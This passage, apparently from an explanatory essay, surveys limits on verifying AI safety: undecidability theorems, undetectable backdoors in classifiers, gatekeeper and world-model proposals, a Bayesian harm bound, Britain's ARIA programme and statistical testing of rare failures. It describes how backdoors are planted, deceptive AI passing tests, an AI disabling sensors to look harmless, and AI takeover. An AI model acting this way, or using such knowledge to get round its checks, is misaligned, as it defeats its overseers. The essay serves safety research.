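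The theorem assumes that programs may use unlimited time and memory, and that the checker must give a correct answer for every possible program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds a speed requirement and argues that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. But an engineer can give up completeness and let the checker answer "unknown". Such a checker never approves an unsafe program, though it may reject a safe one.

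*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to argue that no algorithm can always contain a superintelligence. The paper describes a program that runs any chosen program *T* on an input *I* and then harms people, so it does harm only if *T* stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program will do harm could therefore always determine whether *T* stops, which Turing proved impossible.

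*Superintelligence cannot be contained* moves from arbitrary programs to one superintelligence by assuming that the AI can run any program a computer can run and takes input as complex as the state of the world. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) object to this step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

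Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but think that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be so restricted. Today's AI agents routinely write and run new programs, which gives their view some support. But their theorem doesn't prove that a restricted AI couldn't help with these problems.

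Their definition of containment also excludes some controllers that would protect people. It requires a controller to block harmful actions and permit all others, so one that blocks every action it can't prove harmless doesn't qualify. The invoice guard works this way, so it refuses genuine suppliers who are missing from the list. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

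### Systems built to stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem and proposes building only systems that always stop. A standard neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. If the input has *L* bits, a computer could in principle run the network on all 2^*L* inputs and check each output. That would answer the question, but not within anyone's lifetime, because even at 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, there are about 10^301 possible inputs.

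They therefore suggest a filter in which a "judge" function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy. The filtered system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network has learned. This works only if the network halts and someone can write the judge. Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main difficulty in practice.

The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop, as an AI agent does. Each output then affects the next input, the agent may never stop, and a judge that approves individual outputs doesn't check the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps, with perhaps 32 possible final states, so that experts can inspect each one. But if a company restarts its agent every morning, it recreates the loop.

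Melo and colleagues emphasise that stopping only makes alignment a question that a computer could settle in principle. A system can do harm and then stop, so it can meet their condition and still be misaligned.

### Answers that exist but take too long

For finite networks, the obstacle is how long a check may take. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects several results on this. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of networks built from neurons like h1 and h2 is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for all such networks would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known, such as the hardest scheduling puzzles. In 2026 Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that checking is harder still for a simplified type of transformer, in which each step attends to only one earlier position.

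These theorems are about the worst case. If the usual assumptions of computer science hold, they rule out a tool that works quickly on every network, including one that someone has made hard to check. Many actual networks are easier to check. In the 2025 competition, the winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with a proof in 1,493 cases and a counterexample in 1,082.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves a similar result for AI policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. Verifying that a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so a single counterexample can quickly show that a policy is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety for every safe policy. According to the paper, the problem remains coNP-complete if the verifier tolerates an error rate below the smallest possible non-zero one.

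This condition makes the second result much weaker than it sounds. If a policy has 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, the smallest possible non-zero error rate is about one in 10^30, so tolerating less than that means tolerating no errors. A regulator who accepts one failure in 100 million could get that assurance from random sampling, given enough trials and inputs that resemble real use. The theorem is a serious obstacle only for someone who needs to exclude every failure, as a developer might if one failure could cause a catastrophe.

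### A trigger that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, gives reason to doubt that typical networks are easy to check, a possibility that worst-case theorems leave open. In the paper's scenario, a company pays an outsider to train a classifier, and the outsider hides a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then change an input slightly and get the answer they want. For example, a fraudster could alter a few details of a loan application to get it approved.

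Their first theorem covers any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, the outsider can add a backdoor that nobody can detect by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Finding an input that activates it would be as hard as forging a signature. Someone who inspects the network itself might still notice what was added.

The second theorem covers an inspector who can see all the weights and training data, but it applies to a much narrower type of network, which combines random features of the input in a simple way. Here the outsider tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The inspector cannot efficiently distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, unless a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

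This result is more troubling than Rice's theorem because it concerns the ordinary output of a training method rather than unusual programs written to defeat a checker. An efficient checker that approved most honest networks of this type and rejected those with a backdoor could be used to tell the two apart, which this result rules out. Any efficient checker must therefore either miss backdoors or fail to approve most of the honest networks.

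The theorem doesn't show that such a backdoor is possible in a large language model that inspectors can examine, or that ordinary training would create one by accident. Outsiders are also less of a threat to a company that trains its own models and controls the random numbers. A greater threat may be a misaligned model that helps train its successor, the route to catastrophe that Hubinger described.

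Developers might still remove a backdoor without finding it, for instance by retraining the model. *The Alignment Trap* argues that this can't work reliably. Its proof takes any change that preserves the model's capabilities and constructs a policy whose backdoor survives that change. Because the policy is chosen after the change is fixed, the proof doesn't show that one backdoor survives every change a developer might try. It also doesn't cover changes that sacrifice some capability.

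### Rules with more than one meaning

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, considers a different check, in which an AI examines its own reading of its rules. In the paper, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and logical constraints exclude some combinations. In Young's example, "be helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "protect privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations at all.

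An AI that gives users what they request needs a record of the conversation, so it cannot satisfy the strict reading of privacy. An AI that must correct misconceptions has to serve users' best interests rather than their requests. Three terms with two readings each give eight combinations, and five of these satisfy both constraints. With *n* such terms there are 2^*n* combinations, and Young proves that deciding whether any of them is consistent is NP-complete.

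He concludes that an AI that responds quickly can't have fully checked its reading of a complex set of rules. This holds for the hardest cases with many ambiguous terms, but a computer can check all the readings of 20 such terms, about a million, in a moment. Developers can also remove ambiguities before they train the model. The theorem doesn't cover behaviour, so even an AI that finds a consistent reading might ignore it.

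Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete. He proposes safety limits that physical devices enforce regardless of what the software does.

### Can developers train a network to be verifiable?

The usual reply to all these theorems is that nobody needs to verify every program, because developers can use only programs designed for verification, as the makers of seL4 did. This is sound for conventional software, but it works for neural networks only if training can produce a network that is both easy to verify and good at its job.

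On a small scale, networks can be trained or designed to be easier to verify. Developers can compute interval bounds during training and penalise the network when the worst case within them is bad. Training then favours weights for which even this crude method gives useful bounds. Other researchers choose a structure that suits verification, such as two-input lattice networks, which have fast, specialised verification methods.

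Another group of problems in the competition uses ReluSplitter, a program that turns a network into one that gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. Two equally safe networks can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to prove safe. That is encouraging for a developer who can choose the easier one, but good behaviour alone won't make a network verifiable.

Making a model easier to verify usually makes it perform worse. One of the two small vision transformers was trained with a mild penalty of this kind, and it classified 62 per cent of the test images correctly. Ordinary image classifiers get well over 90 per cent on the same set. Much of the gap comes from the network's small size and from training against deliberately altered images, but these choices were also made to help verification. A company that accepted such limits would be at a disadvantage against competitors that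 did not.

Before anyone can verify a general-purpose model, developers must also state the requirement formally. "Give good medical advice" has no formula, and training a network to be easy to verify does not provide one.

For now, it is more practical to leave the large model unverified and put a small verified program between it and the world. Melo and colleagues' judge and the invoice guard are both programs of this kind. The invoice guard only has to consult a list, but a program checking a vaccine design or a plan to run a power grid would have to predict what would happen when people carried it out.

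## Could a proof cover an AI acting in the open world?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to give the checking program that ability. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should overstate the range of possible outcomes. The specification should express limits on risk that society has chosen, ideally through public deliberation.

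If the verifier can show that each output is acceptable, the network that produced it can be as opaque as today's models, and nobody has to prove anything about its weights.

### Bridges before and after structural theory

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because the results apply only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a failure may still fail once people get used to driverless cars and drive more aggressively around them. A deceptive AI may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

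Their historical example is bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers later gained a much deeper theoretical understanding of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

That is more than a sixtyfold improvement, although better steel and regular inspections probably account for some of it. Engineers can use theory to calculate the load on a bridge before it is built, which they couldn't do from a list of earlier collapses. But 0.4 per cent per decade is still one failure a year for every 2,500 bridges, a far higher rate than Russell would accept for human extinction. Engineers also achieved that rate mostly with calculations and generous safety margins rather than formal proofs, and they were designing against natural forces such as rivers, not an adversary searching for weak points.

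### From no world model to every possible world

The framework includes weak methods as well as strong ones. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with the assumptions hidden in the training data | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
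| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts (level 4) | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated tests that use the AI's internal states to look for failures (level 5) | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The invoice guard is at the top of the first scale. Its rule holds whatever the suppliers and banks do. But a rule about harm needs a world model, and the most ambitious kind, at level 4, requires verifying that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Nobody can predict human behaviour that precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should include everything people might do and that the specification should hold in every case.

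Their examples start with translating code between programming languages, where the world model is little more than a description of the program's inputs. They end with a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes and verifies that they will stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems.

### One instruction at the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a program that blocks any action an AI proposes unless the action comes with a valid certificate of safety. Suppose an AI balances an electricity grid by deciding every 15 minutes how much power the gas and nuclear stations should generate, and it now proposes 20 gigawatts (GW).

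According to the gatekeeper's world model, demand over the next 15 minutes will be between 29.6 and 30.4 GW, and wind farms will supply between 9.5 and 10.5 GW. The specification requires that supply and demand never differ by more than 1 GW, the most that the grid's batteries can make up or absorb. The AI attaches a certificate with two lines of arithmetic:

largest shortage = 30.4 − (9.5 + 20) = 0.9 GW

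largest surplus = (10.5 + 20) − 29.6 = 0.9 GW

The gatekeeper checks the arithmetic, finds both results below 1 GW, and sends the instruction to the power stations. If the AI had proposed 19.8 GW, the shortage could have reached 1.1 GW and the gatekeeper would have rejected the proposal. A certificate for a real grid would have to cover thousands of lines and generators, but checking it would still be much easier than finding it.

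The operator can't simply switch the AI off after a refusal, because the grid needs some instruction. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a simpler, trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest monitoring whether events still fit the world model. If the wind farms' output fell to 9.4 GW, the backup would take over even though no harm had occurred.

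But a storm might force many wind farms to shut down within a minute, leaving only 8 GW. The shortage could then reach 2.4 GW, and parts of the country would lose power before the backup could respond. The certificate would still be correct, because it covered only wind output between 9.5 and 10.5 GW.

The risk of such an error builds up with repetition, as it did for the invoice guard. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will remain safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. The grid AI acts about 35,000 times a year. If ε is one in a million, the risk of failure could be as high as 3.4 per cent a year. To reduce this limit to one in 100 million, ε would have to be about one in 3.5 trillion, and no weather record is long enough to support such a figure.

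A useful gatekeeper will also refuse some harmless actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the limits on program checking to gatekeepers and proves that none can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a similar theorem for AI agents. A grid operator with a good backup controller can tolerate these unnecessary refusals.

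### A limit on the probability of harm

Someone had to supply the ranges for wind and demand. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a system that learns its world model from data. The system assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule with each new observation. Each theory implies some probability of harm for any proposed action.

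Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, it may outvote the one member who correctly foresees a disaster. Acting on the most pessimistic forecast would be safer, but some members may hold theories that hardly fit the evidence, and the committee would then forbid almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore drop the implausible theories and use the most pessimistic forecast among the rest.

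To decide which theories to keep, the system ranks them by their current probability. A theory stays if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at all times and for every action:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

The condition is that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, meaning the probability the system gave that theory before seeing any data.

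The proof is short. Misleading observations can temporarily lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, so the system always keeps the true theory. The highest forecast among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's forecast.

Suppose the grid operator considers four theories and initially gives each a probability of 25 per cent. It accepts a 10 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, so α must be below 2.5 per cent, and it chooses 2 per cent. After some months of data, the theories give these forecasts for one proposed instruction:

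| Theory | Current probability | Share of the combined probability so far | Forecast chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.01% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.1% |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 5% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 20% |

The system drops theory D, whose share is below 2 per cent. The probability-weighted average forecast is about 0.7 per cent, so a gatekeeper that applied a 1 per cent limit to this average would allow the instruction. The cautious gatekeeper uses theory C's forecast of 5 per cent and blocks the instruction.

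A 10 per cent chance that the guarantee fails is far too high for a dangerous system. If the operator wants 0.1 per cent, α must be below 0.025 per cent, so the system must include theory D again and the limit on the risk rises to 20 per cent. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below one in a billion. A more certain guarantee requires the system to keep more theories, including far-fetched ones, so it will refuse more harmless actions.

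Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simple simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and receives a reward, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to zero, the safeguard prevented most explosions by refusing nearly everything, so the agent earned little. With α close to one, it seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the safeguard did about as well as one that used the average forecast. The game has 1,024 theories, so a guarantee at the 99 per cent level needs an α below about one in 100,000, which is at the overcautious end.

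Even a safeguard that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 per cent chance of an explosion per action. An agent that took 25 actions at that limit would have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

The guarantee disappears if the true theory is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations from an unchanging source, the probabilities then concentrate on whichever theories come closest to the truth in predicting the data, and these may be badly wrong about harm. If no theory includes a fault that disconnects wind farms in a rare kind of storm, the system will favor the theory that best fits ordinary weather. Years without such a storm will make it more confident in that theory. Bengio and colleagues list finding a bound that doesn't need one theory to be right about everything as an open problem.

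The system might also learn the wrong meaning of harm. While the sensors work, "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" fit the data equally well. If the AI disables a sensor, the data start to favour the second theory. With a small enough α, the system very probably keeps both theories until the sensors first fail. It could therefore avoid that failure, provided the true theory counts tampering with sensors as harm.

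Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, because calculating them exactly would take far too long with enough theories to describe the world. The theorem doesn't cover the network's errors, and the researchers ask how developers could stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

### Thirty-six trillion cells

In a 2024 criticism of guaranteed safe AI, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can translate the relevant parts of the world into symbols precisely enough. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to check the landing software for internal faults. But according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions. About half of all such missions have failed, so about 40 per cent would fail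 even with perfect software.

Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that makes a DNA sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to people would require a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body it was simulating. Scientists at Google had recently mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson added that a buyer could not easily check that the machine they had was the one described in the proof.

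Part of this criticism doesn't apply to another proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues, for machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences rather than a simulated body. But it would make any sequence that is not on its list, including a new pathogen. The invoice guard doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks every account that is not on its list.

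Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and commented on Dalrymple and colleagues' paper before publication. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of their world model that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." The developer now has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers ask directly what could go wrong and why, though he still wants formal verification as one method among several.

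Moving the problem has some value. A meteorologist who knows nothing about AI can tell the grid operator that 9.5 GW is too optimistic in a storm, but could not find the same assumption in a neural network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer their method to one with hidden assumptions, but the explicit assumptions may still be false.

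They also argue that an AI can't be very dangerous unless it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing. An AI trying to seize power needs only one plan that works, while a gatekeeper has to assess every plan the AI proposes. The AI's ability to predict the world may also be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can audit.

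A participant in the online debate about Dickson's criticism raised a problem with the specification. Formal methods can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. A proof that the program also breaks nothing elsewhere would have to cover every other system it might reach, including those systems' unknown faults. For example, a series of ordinary requests to an old database server on the internet might trigger an undiscovered bug. The developer could forbid the program to affect anything outside itself, but then it would be useless.

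This objection seems the most serious, because it applies even to software, where every detail of the surroundings could in principle be known. Better physics or biology would not remove it. It would be a problem for a gatekeeper that had to rule out a catastrophe, but not for one that only has to keep a grid's imbalance below 1 GW.

### Protecting infrastructure from AI

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered many of these critics. He pointed out that physicists already have complete equations for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable simplified models for their fields. One critic replied that nobody could use the equations alone to work out how water freezes under high pressure. Both claims can be true, because the equations could be complete but take far too long to solve for a glass of water, let alone a person.

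Omohundro's main example was again the bridge. Engineers have precise rules for building bridges that stand for centuries. People could write these rules in a formal language, an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows them, and anyone could check the proof. The same critic objected that the rules work because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever they left out. Omohundro agreed that present engineering standards would not withstand powerful adversaries, and concluded that people need proofs against every attack available to a specified class of adversary. Someone would still have to list what the adversary can do, and the critic's point was that such lists have gaps.

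He also brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. Another participant doubted that better proofs would have helped, because managers cut corners and crews ignore manuals even when the design is sound. Omohundro proposed formal rules for every stage, from raw materials to maintenance, with records that nobody can falsify. Such records could show who inspected a generator and when, but not whether the inspector had looked carefully.

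A reader asked Omohundro whether anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, and he described a narrower goal. He wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, using software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and encryption that no mathematical attack can break. He said that identifying safe DNA sequences and detecting bad intentions in a large neural network might be possible one day, but weren't his main proposal.

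This goal is much more realistic, because a bank can verify its own software without knowing anything about the AI that might attack it. An untrusted AI could even write the software, if it also supplied a proof. Omohundro expected AI systems to become very good at such proofs by 2026, and the machine-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem suggests he was nearly right. But he also wants to protect social institutions against manipulation, and nobody knows how to state that requirement formally.

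Secure infrastructure would make a takeover harder, but it would not guarantee that an AI never attempts one or never succeeds. The same reader observed that a misaligned AI could secretly build its own factories. Omohundro acknowledged that this could be a huge problem. The future he hopes for requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the years before that happens the most dangerous.

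### Britain's £59 million attempt

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, set out to build a gatekeeper through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, first directed by David Dalrymple. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024) describes the gatekeeper as an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular use, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. In April 2024 The Next Web reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate the idea in one such field by the end of the programme.

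The work had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for the machine learning strand, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but then cancelled it. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

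ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple suggested that their first demonstration be a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the public internet.

Later ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in fields such as energy, and turned to cybersecurity. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." Open availability matters because a gatekeeper protects only the people who use one. If anyone can get a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, even a perfect gatekeeper on the electricity grid would not stop someone from using the model to attack a hospital.

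Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a further reason in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software. Much like Omohundro, ARIA has moved from making AI safe towards protecting other things from it.

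ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant because companies were advancing quickly, and it changed the applications because it no longer expected governments and developers to keep dangerous AI behind gatekeepers. It has not cited a gatekeeper's failure as a reason for either decision, so the change is poor evidence that the original idea is technically impossible. But the programme's main aim is no longer to run the most informative test, which is putting a gatekeeper in charge of something like a grid. Whether anyone can make a world model accurate enough for that job remains almost as uncertain as it was in 2024.

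Proofs seem most useful now in cybersecurity, where a program's own code provides much of the model needed to verify it. Dickson's objections about cells and brains therefore hardly apply. An American military programme has already attacked systems built with verified components such as seL4, including a helicopter, and the components held up. Ammann hopes to extend the tools later to grids, medical devices and epidemiology. She says that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and treats it as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker would catch false proofs from a misaligned AI, but people would still have to check the specifications the AI helps them write.

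By October 2026 the programme had produced more plans and tools than finished systems. In one of the earlier application projects, the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. It was preparing to test the models with industrial partners. ARIA had also announced eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, but it had not announced any results from them. The programme will end in late 2027.

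According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, which advertises the latest round of funding, teams will work in eight-week cycles and a central group of testers will attack each verified system. A proof covers only the attacks that its assumptions allow for, so the testers would help most by finding an attack that nobody had thought to include.

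## How much can testing establish?

ARIA's testers can refute a safety claim with one successful attack. Supporting a claim takes far longer, because the next attack might work however many have failed. The strength of this support depends mainly on how long the system has withstood attacks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. As with the invoice agent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the failure rate at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

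(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, because at any higher rate more than 95 in 100 runs of 300 trials would include a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and below one in a billion takes about three billion.

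Each failure increases the number of trials needed. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. A tester who sees one failure in three million trials therefore needs about 1.7 million more without a failure to establish the same bound as three million trials with no failures.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If the cars' death rate were the same as that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 per cent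 would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. By 2016, Google's self-driving fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

Less severe events are much easier to test for. Human driving leads to 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' performance becomes harder to measure as it improves.

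### A million years of testing

Software engineers had reached similar conclusions in the 1990s about computers that control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, and testers with 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

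Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

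Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Someone who starts with a favourable opinion of the program needs less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that opinion. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program will probably last a million must already believe something nearly as strong before the test begins.

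A company's good safety record doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe AI models, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh is unsafe, even if it were as similar to the first ten as they were to one another.

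These results are still part of engineering practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, because they can run many copies of a model quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the testing time drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. Chatbots already answer billions of queries a day, so three billion short test conversations are conceivable.

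But somebody must judge the answers. If an automatic judge raises a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, people have to review 300,000 of the three billion. If it misses half the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. Longer tasks also slow testing, since a million copies would need about four months to finish three billion one-hour tasks. Running more copies can't establish that a system meets Russell's limit on extinction, because nobody can run trials that risk extinction.

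### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, does this by studying each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the query produces a given behaviour on one attempt. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might still comply once in a million attempts. For a specified harmful answer, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

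They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If *p* is the probability for the worst query in *n*, then −ln *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that this factor is one half:

| Worst query in | −ln *p* | Chance of a harmful answer per attempt | Source |
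|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 485 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 29% | forecast |

If the developer had tried each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. The trend suggests that among a million queries, one would produce a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time.

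Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with results from the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The method usually erred on the safe side, but it underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases. It also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

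A company could use such forecasts to find weaknesses before millions of users do. But the forecasts are not guarantees, because the straight line is based on only the ten highest scores, and the researchers checked it over at most a thousandfold range. The method also works only if dangerous queries are extreme versions of ordinary ones. For example, an agent that pays any invoice containing a certain odd phrase would show no trend until somebody used the phrase.

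### Estimating what is too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, has worked on even rarer events. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the chance that a model produces a particular word or part of a word when that chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used tiny transformers with one, two or four layers so that they could find the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion random inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

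In importance sampling, the tester looks for inputs that cause the rare output and samples them more often. Suppose the output occurs once in a billion random inputs. If the tester draws the inputs that cause it a million times more often than normal, it appears about once in 1,000 draws, or about 65 times in the available runs. Weighting each appearance by one millionth gives an unbiased estimate of the original rate. But the method fails if the tester can't find any input that causes the output, which is the usual difficulty with a hidden trigger.

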